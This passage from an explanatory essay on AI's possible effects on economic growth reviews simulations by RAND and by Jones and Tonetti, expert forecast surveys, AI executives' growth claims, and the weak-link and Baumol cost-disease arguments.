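But these countries were catching up. They could copy existing technology, move farm workers into factories, buy machines from richer countries and sell goods to them. The world as a whole has no richer economy to catch up with or trade with. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth would require only doubling China's best rate, with AI helping do the building. The comparison makes 10 percent growth look achievable if machines can replace workers, but it gives much less support to 30 percent.

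### RAND's result between the camps

Results from a simulation by the research organisation RAND fall between the middle and transformative views. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work and do research. In "Agent World", AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and can copy themselves. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions because many of the right values are unknown.

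Agent World's economy grows 5.8 percent a year on average and Tool World's grows 2 percent, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. A few extreme runs pull up the average, and the median gap is 2.6 points. Because of those runs, Agent World's economy is on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

Sytsma makes many optimistic assumptions about AI, including that each agent does the work of one to ten people, the agents are safe, the transition is smooth and energy never runs short. Growth is usually slower than in Epoch AI's model, largely because the economy invests less, spending 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP on computing hardware. That share and the number of agents each unit of computing can support affect the results most. In about 2 percent of runs, the agents are so inefficient and scarce that Tool World grows faster.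 Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes rather than predictions, so the 3.8 points is best read as an average over very uncertain assumptions.

### Land, energy and raw materials

Even robots need land, electricity and metals. If the supply of any of these is fixed and nothing can replace it, growth must eventually stop, though it is unclear how soon.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for them to grow to 67 times their current area. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. They add that rare-earth metals, which many electronic products need, exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so mining them mainly requires energy.

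If the economy needed proportionally more land and energy as it grew, with no improvement in efficiency, the land would last 16 years at 30 percent growth and 44 years at 10 percent. A tenth of the sunlight would be enough for about 24 years of growth at 30 percent. These limits would end explosive growth within a generation or so, but they wouldn't prevent it from starting. People would want to keep most farmland and forest, which would bring the land limit closer, though they could delay the limits by building upwards and using energy more efficiently.

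Scarce resources can also slow growth long before they run out. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that endless growth from capital alone depends on a "knife-edge" assumption. If doubling capital produces even slightly less than double the output, growth eventually fades. This objection is correct, and a fixed amount of land is enough to make growth fade, but the slowdown could take a very long time. Land and other natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, so suppose capital has a weight of 0.95 in production instead of 1. In the example where capital grows 11 percent a year, it would still grow by almost 8 percent a year after the capital stock had become 100 times larger.

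In the very long run, growth would again depend on new technology, but it would need much less of it. Trammell and Korinek divide by 1 minus capital's weight, the same step that turns TFP gains into GDP gains.

With capital's weight at about a third, as it is today, technology that improves 1 percent a year supports output growth of 1.5 percent a year. With a weight of 0.95, the same improvement supports growth of 20 percent a year.

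This reply is weakest in assuming that resources' share of income will stay at 5 percent. Resources may be cheap today because people have kept finding ways to use less of them, and energy is hard to replace at short notice. If machines multiplied faster than resource-saving technology improved, resources' share of income would rise. If it reached 20 percent, the same technology would support growth of only 5 percent. Trammell and Korinek still expect a long period of acceleration before resources hold growth back, if AI automates both production and research. Epoch AI's model can't help settle this because its default settings give natural resources no weight.

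A more immediate limit is how fast people can build. Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts of power by 2030, nearly four times the 2022 level. Sunlight is plentiful, but using it to power data centres requires solar panels, power lines and permits.

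## What economists, forecasters and executives predict

The typical economist expects growth far below 10 percent a year, even if machines become able to do most human work. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

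Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers reflect more thought than most polls get. But only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The 69 economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the main results little.

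### Three levels of AI by 2030

The survey separates forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of their economic effects. Respondents gave the odds that each of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

| Progress by 2030 | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
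| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Beat people at most mental and physical tasks; do years of research in months or days; work in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

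Economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, and AI experts gave 62 percent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey.

These odds would probably be higher today, since AI agents already finish many software jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Higher odds might not change the growth forecasts much, though. In February 2026, a separate panel that Karger and colleagues use for comparison considered rapid progress more likely than their own respondents had, but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

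### Growth of 2.5 percent, or 3.5 with rapid progress

Respondents forecast average yearly real GDP growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, which the table labels 2030 and 2050. They first gave a forecast based on everything they believed about AI and the economy, then one that assumed rapid progress. All figures are medians. The last column shows the range that a typical respondent thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the true figure.

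| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI | 80% range, 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3 to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0 to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5 to 7.1% |

The 2.5 percent forecast is barely above the 2.4 percent average for 2021 to 2025, but it is optimistic compared with most other forecasts. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. Of the nine other forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for the late 2020s, only the White House budget office's 2.8 percent is higher.

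Keeping growth at 2.5 percent would also be harder in 2050 than it is now. Economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 58.3 percent by then, mostly because the population is ageing. Output per worker would have to grow faster to keep total growth at the same rate. They accordingly expect growth in total factor productivity (TFP) to rise from 1.0 to 1.5 percent a year.

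Economists' forecasts for different rates of AI progress are the best guide to how much growth they think AI itself will add. For the late 2020s, the median growth forecast is 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. The difference between slow and rapid progress is 1.3 points, which fits the middle view. Growth of 3.5 percent in the 2040s would still make a large difference over time. The economists forecast real GDP of $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid progress, 25 percent more than their overall forecast of $43.7 trillion.

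Economists forecast higher growth if AI progresses rapidly, but they are also less certain about it. A typical economist's 80 percent range for growth in the late 2020s is 1.0 to 4.0 percent overall and 1.2 to 5.5 percent with rapid AI progress, so the extra uncertainty is mostly about how high growth could go. The AI experts' forecasts go higher still. If progress is rapid, their combined forecasts for 2050 imply about a one in ten chance that growth will reach at least 10 percent, the threshold for the transformative view.

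The low end of the range is growth of about 1 percent, even though machines outperform people at most tasks. In their written explanations, economists mention war, social unrest and large numbers of people leaving work. Even in the median forecast, fewer people working offsets some of AI's benefit. With rapid progress, economists expect labour productivity to grow 4.0 percent a year by 2050, half a point faster than GDP, while the share of adults in the workforce falls to 55 percent.

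Economists most often cited slow adoption as their reason for expecting so little from such capable AI. They predicted that generative AI would assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, or 24 percent if AI progresses rapidly. They also cited shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build data centres and power plants. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs.

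### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham, whose collection of published forecasts appeared in late 2025, concluded that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, not about economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by combining the economists' forecasts into one wide distribution and splitting its variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts.

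| Source of the spread in economists' GDP growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the level of AI | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about the level of AI | 0.3% | 0.3% |

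Individual economists' own uncertainty accounts for more than 80 percent of the spread in forecasts. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4 percent of the spread for 2030, with 16.1 percentage points coming from disagreement about economic effects and 0.3 from disagreement about AI progress. Economists who agree about AI progress still differ on how quickly firms will adopt AI, whether new jobs will replace lost ones and how governments will respond.

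The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid AI progress between about 7 and 20 percent. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to their growth forecasts for the late 2020s, so moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points. Their forecasts of growth with rapid progress vary much more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

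If everyone thought rapid progress would bring growth of 20 percent, the same difference in odds would change expected growth by more than two points, and beliefs about AI would matter a great deal. The finding therefore applies to people who think even excellent AI adds about a point to growth. Cunningham's collection includes much higher forecasts, so both conclusions could be right about the people they describe.

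The calculation also understates the importance of beliefs about AI. Respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for rapid progress, so Karger and colleagues had to combine slow and moderate progress into one category. If one economist forecasts lower growth than another because she expects slow rather than moderate progress, the difference is therefore classed as a disagreement about economics rather than about AI. But median growth differs by only 0.6 points between slow and moderate progress, too little to overturn the result. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have interpreted the same description of AI differently, for example by assuming faster progress in software than in robots.

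### The Clark Center panels

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls well-known economists, which partly makes up for the shortage of them in the larger survey. In late 2025 it asked whether AI would "lead to a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person over ten years in the United States and Western Europe. The Clark Center's *AI and Growth* (2025) reports the results with each vote weighted by the economist's confidence. The American panel lists 45 economists.

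| Panel | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| Europe | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

Few economists on either panel rejected the idea, but about half were unsure. The Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* defines a substantial effect as one large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, which makes the answers hard to compare with a numerical forecast. An economist who expected an extra half point of growth and one who expected an extra ten points could both have agreed with the statement.

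The comments suggest that those who agreed expected a gain closer to half a point. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, thought AI would more likely than not add at least 0.5 points to productivity growth. Chad Syverson expected substantial gains that official figures would at first understate, in line with the J-curve he helped develop. Acemoglu wrote that AI would need applications that raise productivity and that "these aren't around yet".

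Richard Thaler, a Nobel laureate at Chicago, was more sceptical in an earlier Clark Center poll. He asked why AI would make a difference if the internet and the smartphone together "did not move the needle".

Economists are also divided about the next few years. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported in January that the chief economists it surveyed expected meaningful productivity gains from AI in the biggest economies within a year or two. But in a later Clark Center poll of 45 economists, nearly 60 percent thought AI would lower inflation and the neutral interest rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over two years, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Both groups could be right if the early gains are small.

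### What AI company leaders have said

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known executive forecast in a February 2026 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Asked what AI would do "if everything goes amazingly", Amodei said he could "see a world" where growth in rich countries reached something like 10 or 15 percent a year. He was much more tentative than most retellings suggest. He then widened the range to "five, 10, 15" and added that there was no science of calculating such numbers, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026).

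Amodei extrapolated from Anthropic's revenue, which was growing tenfold a year, and suspected that the wider industry was growing at a similar rate. If that continued for a few more years, AI companies would be adding $1 trillion of revenue a year. He estimated the size of the economy at $20 trillion to $30 trillion, and inferred that growth would be a few percentage points higher.

But revenue isn't GDP, since AI that a business buys is not final output. The gain to GDP could be smaller than AI companies' sales, or larger if AI is worth far more to its buyers than it costs. Even if all of it counted toward GDP, $1 trillion of revenue would be about 3 percent of a $30 trillion economy. To add 10 percentage points to growth, the industry would have to increase its annual revenue by about $3 trillion every year.

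Amodei's other statements are also conditional. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that growth "will come very easily" if companies build very powerful models, but that sharing the benefits will not. Ojha reports in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, called sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent plausible once AI meaningfully speeds up science.

Elon Musk's forecast is easier to test because it gives a number and a year and attaches no conditions. On 18 September 2026 he wrote on X that his "guess" was that AI would roughly double American growth in 2027, from about 2 to about 4 percent, "maybe even more". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reproduces the post. Goldman Sachs expects 2.4 percent for 2027. In the survey, 4 percent is at the top of a typical economist's 80 percent range for the late 2020s, although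 growth is more likely to be unusually high in a single year than on average over five years. Official figures will show by early 2028 whether Musk was right about growth, but they won't show how much of it AI caused.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that he was describing "singularity-like conditions", a term for runaway technological change, and that he called the prospect outlandish. American GDP is a little over $30 trillion at current prices, so it would have to grow roughly 9 percent a year for four years, or about 7 percent after inflation of 2 percent. Economists in the survey expect a similar total, $43.7 trillion, in 2050, but their figure uses the prices of an earlier year, when a dollar bought more.

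Sam Altman of OpenAI has been less specific. In a June 2025 essay that Karger and colleagues quote, he predicts that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while the world becomes much richer. His prediction describes the direction of change but can't be scored as a growth forecast.

Others in the industry have made larger claims. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. It also cites a post by Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Musk endorsed the post. OODA Loop takes it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but Douglas didn't say the economy would double every year. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of about 15 percent a year, and three about 23 percent.

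Journalists also tend to pass on the most dramatic version of a forecast. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, Harford (2025) advises anyone who wants press coverage for a growth forecast to "make it a big one". Amodei's range started at 5 percent, but the figure that circulated was 10 to 15 percent.

### Money and inside knowledge

AI companies need investors, and forecasts of enormous growth help attract them. This is a good reason to discount what their leaders say, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Amodei has also warned that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. That warning could turn the public against AI, though it also makes the product sound powerful.

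A company's spending may reveal more about its leader's beliefs than public forecasts do. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has planned Anthropic's spending more cautiously than the largest technology companies have because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He evidently isn't sure enough about the timing of the boom to risk the company on it. His growth figures are best read as a description of what could happen rather than a prediction for a particular date.

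Inside knowledge of the technology does not explain the gap, even though insiders see models before the public does and know how quickly earlier ones improved. If it did, AI experts should have given much better odds of fast progress than economists did, but the two groups gave nearly identical odds of moderate or rapid progress. Their growth forecasts differ much more once both assume rapid progress, with AI experts predicting 5.3 percent for 2050 and economists 3.5 percent. That difference is about economics, where AI researchers have no obvious advantage.

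The survey also shows that the company leaders expect much faster growth than most others in their field. The AI experts' median forecast for 2050 is 3.0 percent overall, far below Amodei's 10 to 15 percent. The comparison is imperfect because nearly half of these experts were policy researchers, and the heads of the leading companies may know things that most of their staff don't. Even so, many people who work on AI don't expect explosive growth.

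Economists also disagree about how much AI could raise growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's forecast of a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent in total over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek, another prominent economist, in which GDP grows up to 18 percent a year. Korinek's figure assumes that machines can do all human work, whereas Acemoglu's is a forecast for the next decade, so the two are not directly comparable.

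### The view from one's own workplace

AI has changed software companies faster than almost any other business. In the Douthat interview, Amodei says it spread quickly through programming because developers are used to rapid change and are socially close to the people who build AI, not because the models are inherently better at code. He expects banks, manufacturers and customer service departments to adopt AI more slowly. Amodei, the leader with the most famous growth forecast, therefore accepts much of the economists' argument about adoption and differs mainly on how long the delay will last.

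At Davos in January 2026, Amodei also worried about a "zeroth world" of some 10 million people, mostly around Silicon Valley, whose economy grows 50 percent a year while everyone else is left out, according to Chiang's notes in *Read With Me*. If that group produced 5 percent of American output, its boom would add 2.5 percentage points to national growth in the first year. National growth would then look something like the middle view, despite the explosive growth within the group.

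Executives in other industries can make a similar mistake about jobs. Jamie Dimon, who runs the bank JPMorgan Chase, argues that AI "will eliminate jobs". He may well be right, but if a bank does the same work with 10 percent fewer people, national output doesn't rise until the people it cut find other work.

### Economists and the past

Economists have their own bias, which is to assume that growth will continue much as before. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* says that many treat the steady postwar trend as the safest basis for a forecast and think that abilities no machine yet has are too speculative to model. The survey may have strengthened this bias, because its forecasting page prominently displayed past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to those rates.

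Economists have good reasons for forecasting modest growth, though. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A growth forecast based on computing power alone would have been badly wrong. The superforecasters' answers also support the economists, because superforecasters aren't committed to any theory of growth and they too forecast 2.5 percent overall and only 4.0 percent in 2050 with rapid progress.

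The economists' growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress is harder to defend than their forecast for 2030. In that scenario, machines can do most work as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030, leaving firms 20 years to adopt them. The economists expect AI to assist with 62 percent of working hours by 2050. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect growth near 3 percent in the late 2020s, but a weak reason to expect only 3.5 percent two decades later, when many of the delayed gains should be arriving.

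Economists' forecasts about jobs suggest another possible limit on growth. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect care and service work to employ 57 percent of the labour force by 2050, up from about 46 percent today. That would make sense if people still wanted other people to do this work, and if its productivity grew slowly however good the machines became.

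## How far the tasks AI cannot do hold back the rest

If nursing and child care stay slow while machines speed up everything else, they will eventually limit how fast the whole economy can grow. Economists call such tasks weak links. The idea comes partly from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals brittle. It would have exploded even if every other part had been flawless. The accident partly inspired Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of economic development, as Charles Jones explains in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist.

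Jones (2026) applies the idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth but expects weak links to delay most of the gain. Computers can invert a matrix, a routine step in statistics, almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. For the same reason, some programmers who use AI have increased the amount of code they write far more than the amount of software they release. Jones adds that weak links don't delay the harm AI could do, because breaking one link can disable a chain. His estimates come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which Jones and Tonetti revised in March 2026 and still call preliminary.

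### What infinitely good software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti start with an extreme case in which AI makes one part of the economy infinitely productive and leaves the rest as it was. Call total output *Y*, the output of the improved part *X*, the output of the rest *R* and the elasticity of substitution between them σ. The standard formula is:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

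The weights *a* and *b* reflect how important each part is. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the right-hand side equals that part's share of GDP. If the improved part has share *s*, its term makes up a fraction *s* of the total and the other term makes up 1 − *s*.

When σ is below one, the exponent is negative. A larger number raised to a negative power gives a smaller result, so the first term shrinks to zero as *X* becomes infinite. The right-hand side falls to 1 − *s* of its old value:

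(new Y ÷ old Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s

Solving for output gives:

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, and Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. Unlimited free software would then make GDP (1 ÷ 0.98)^0.43 ≈ 1.009 times as large, a gain of less than 1 percent. They also consider cognitive work, meaning all the work a person could do remotely on a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one-third. If that work became unlimited and free, GDP would be 1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19 times as large, a gain of 19 percent (Jones and Tonetti report 18).

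| σ | Exponent, σ/(1−σ) | Gain from unlimited software (s = 2%) | Gain from unlimited cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 6% | 238% |

If σ were one, both gains would be infinite, because no task would be essential. Conversable Economist also reports a gain of 19 percent from Jones's essay, but for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, the value that the blogger Bayesian Investor attributes to a later version of the paper. At that value, the gain from unlimited cognitive work would be only 11 percent if such work makes up a third of GDP.

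The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces do nothing afterwards, which is why unlimited software seems to be worth less than the 2 percent of GDP that the country already spends on it. If everyone who does cognitive work moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, those jobs would have about twice as many workers. A rough calculation with σ at 0.3 then raises the gain from 19 to 48 percent. Few lawyers would make good electricians straight away, so the true figure is probably in between. Spread over 20 years, the two gains would add about 0.9 and 2 percentage points a year to growth, both within the middle view.

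### How hard it is to replace one task with another

Jones and Tonetti base their elasticity of 0.3 between tasks on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. A review of this research by Gechert and colleagues puts the elasticity between workers and machines at about 0.3, but Alwyn Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the true value for workers and machines, because the studies count two kinds of replacement. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that machines already do and also give them new tasks.

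Spending on computers also suggests a value below one. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for the use of computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. Computer prices fell faster than use grew, as usually happens when something can't easily replace other things.

The evidence that σ is below one is fairly strong, but how far below is uncertain. Acemoglu uses 0.5, which would raise the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19 percent to 50 percent. Epoch AI's model uses about 0.6, which would raise it to 84 percent.

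### Baumol's cost disease

Computers take a shrinking share of income, while work that hardly improves takes a growing share. This pattern is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. His example was a string quartet, which still needs four people and the same amount of time to play a piece. As other industries become more productive and pay more, concert halls have to raise musicians' pay to keep them, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Growth then depends less and less on the industries that improve quickly. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) describes the limit as whatever is essential but hard to improve.

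Coey (2025) illustrates the disease with an economy that produces only houses and computer code. Suppose it has 100 workers, each of whom can produce one house or one unit of code a year, and people want exactly one unit of code with each house. At first, 50 workers build houses and 50 write code.

| Productivity of coders | Workers writing code | Workers building houses | Houses with code |
|---|---|---|---|
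| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first tenfold improvement in coding raises output by 82 percent, but the second raises it by only 9 percent. Growth eventually falls to zero even though coders keep getting better, because nearly everyone ends up building houses.

Coey argues that zero growth in such an economy doesn't mean life has stayed the same. By the time growth stops, code is practically free, and people could be far richer. Coey is right about the growth rate, but cost disease also limits how rich people can get. In the example, their income can at most double. If code could partly replace houses, the limit would rise to about 2.7 times the original income with σ at 0.3, 4 times at 0.5 and 16 times at 0.75. People could therefore become enormously rich while essential work stays slow only if σ were well above the value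 Jones and Tonetti use.

### Where past growth came from

American growth didn't fade as machines improved, and Jones and Tonetti attribute this mainly to automation, which kept moving tasks from people to machines. Their work builds on a chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones that asked how growing automation could be reconciled with steady growth. They divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − workers' rate of improvement)

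Baseline growth comes from workers getting better at their tasks and from other sources unrelated to machines. Automating a task adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP) at first, because firms switch when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving in ways the worker would not have.

In American private business, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1 percent a year, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers:

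−0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6 ≈ 1.2

The gap was at least 3 points in each of the five industries they studied, and 9.5 in computers. They find it plausible that workers hardly improved, because the calculation already accounts for rising education. Without a computer, a graduate today would probably be little better at inverting a matrix or writing an essay than a graduate in 1950.

They also calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but firms had never used them for any task that people still did in 1950. Cost disease would have eliminated at least 87 percent of TFP growth. Machines would have become very good at a fixed list of tasks, those tasks would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have dropped to almost nothing instead of rising to 42 percent. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, the loss would have been at least 20 percent of TFP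 growth in computers, 50 percent in retail and software, and 57 percent in motor vehicles.

Jones and Tonetti's results depend on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, because official statistics don't record which tasks firms have automated. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each one machines did in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

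| Assumption, private business | Machines' yearly improvement over workers | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate (σ = 0.3) | at least 3.6 points | at least 87% |
| σ = 0.1 | at least 2.2 points | at least 57% |
| σ = 0.5 | at least 6.2 points | at least 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast as ChatGPT estimates | at least 0.1 points | not reported |

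A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen. Different values of σ change the size of the result but not the conclusion. Halving the automation rate removes nearly all of the result, because baseline growth then accounts for 1.1 of the 1.2 points. An error that large is quite possible when a language model estimates what share of the work machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary. This would help, but the answers could all be wrong in the same way.

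The estimates have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap between machines and workers at 5 points or more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), a summary of their February seminar, reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth. There is little doubt that machines have improved faster than people, but the 87 percent figure is much less certain.

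### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then use the estimates to simulate the future. In their model, automation speeds up research, and research makes more automation possible. In one simulation, machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business as a whole, and in the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past patterns continue | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
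|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement over workers | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend by 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In the January draft, the slower simulation had income 19 percent above trend by 2060. That gain has since shrunk, but the faster simulation now shows faster growth than before. In a May talk also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) showed newer results in which growth reaches 13 percent. According to Bayesian Investor, it does so by 2040.

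No economy can have infinite income. The model leaves out limits on land and energy, so the result means only that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at about twice its actual rate, so the date of the explosion is better read as about 40 years after the whole economy starts behaving like the computer industry. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

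Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth ends up at 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which workers improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the main version, people's share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth heads very slowly towards 19 percent a year if past patterns continue. All three versions of the slower simulation look the same for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades couldn't show which one was right.

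Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula that shows how much σ matters. Growth eventually explodes if the following number, which they call Φ, is above one:

Φ ≈ (workers' yearly improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth

If past patterns continue, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under one. For the computer industry, where machines take over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, Φ is about two. Raising σ to 0.5 in the slower simulation brings Φ to 1.3, so growth would explode there too, but it would take more than 150 years by another of the paper's approximations. The pace of automation therefore affects the timing more than any plausible change in σ does.

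### Would AI face the same weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Jones and Tonetti estimate its main numbers from decades when machines could do only narrow jobs, and their industry data mostly end in 2017. If AI changes how easily machines can take over new work, past estimates of σ or the automation rate could be a poor guide to the future.

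Among other things, Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model. This would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they are good enough to do. A digital worker would be much like any other machine, and its effect would depend mainly on how many tasks it could do.

Coey's stronger argument is that inventors in Jones and Tonetti's model can't concentrate on the weak links, because new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion. In practice, if nurses became the scarcest and most expensive workers in the economy, companies would have an enormous incentive to build machines that could help nurses or do their work. The model captures part of this, because higher wages make it worthwhile to automate more tasks.

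*Data-Driven Automation* partly supports this objection. In its model, machines improve at a task as firms collect data on it. When tasks are hard to replace with one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with the least data, so those tasks catch up. Automation keeps spreading, and its effect on capital's share of income outweighs cost disease. The result depends on whether firms can collect useful data on every task, which is easier for customer service than for rare emergencies.

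Firms can also redesign work so that a weak link matters less. For example, recordings let millions of people hear Baumol's quartet without hiring four musicians. Jones and Tonetti answer that they already model new methods as better ways to do old tasks, such as using a tractor to till soil. They also tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, which was much more complicated but made many of the same predictions. Their answer works for recordings if the task is "provide music", but not if it is "perform live", so the result depends partly on how broadly ChatGPT defined the tasks on its lists.

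Machines could also create a new weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of having people check what machines produce. It contrasts this with a model by Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually take over every task that growth depends on. Checking is already a large part of some jobs, but machines could eventually do it too.

Bayesian Investor thinks the main disagreement is about timing. He expects robots to match typical people at general physical work by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. Once people are no longer the weak links, he argues, the difficulty of replacing one task with another hardly matters. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that similarly allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree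 with the logic, since growth in their own model becomes explosive when machines can do everything. But they think people will still be needed for several decades for some work, such as comforting a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

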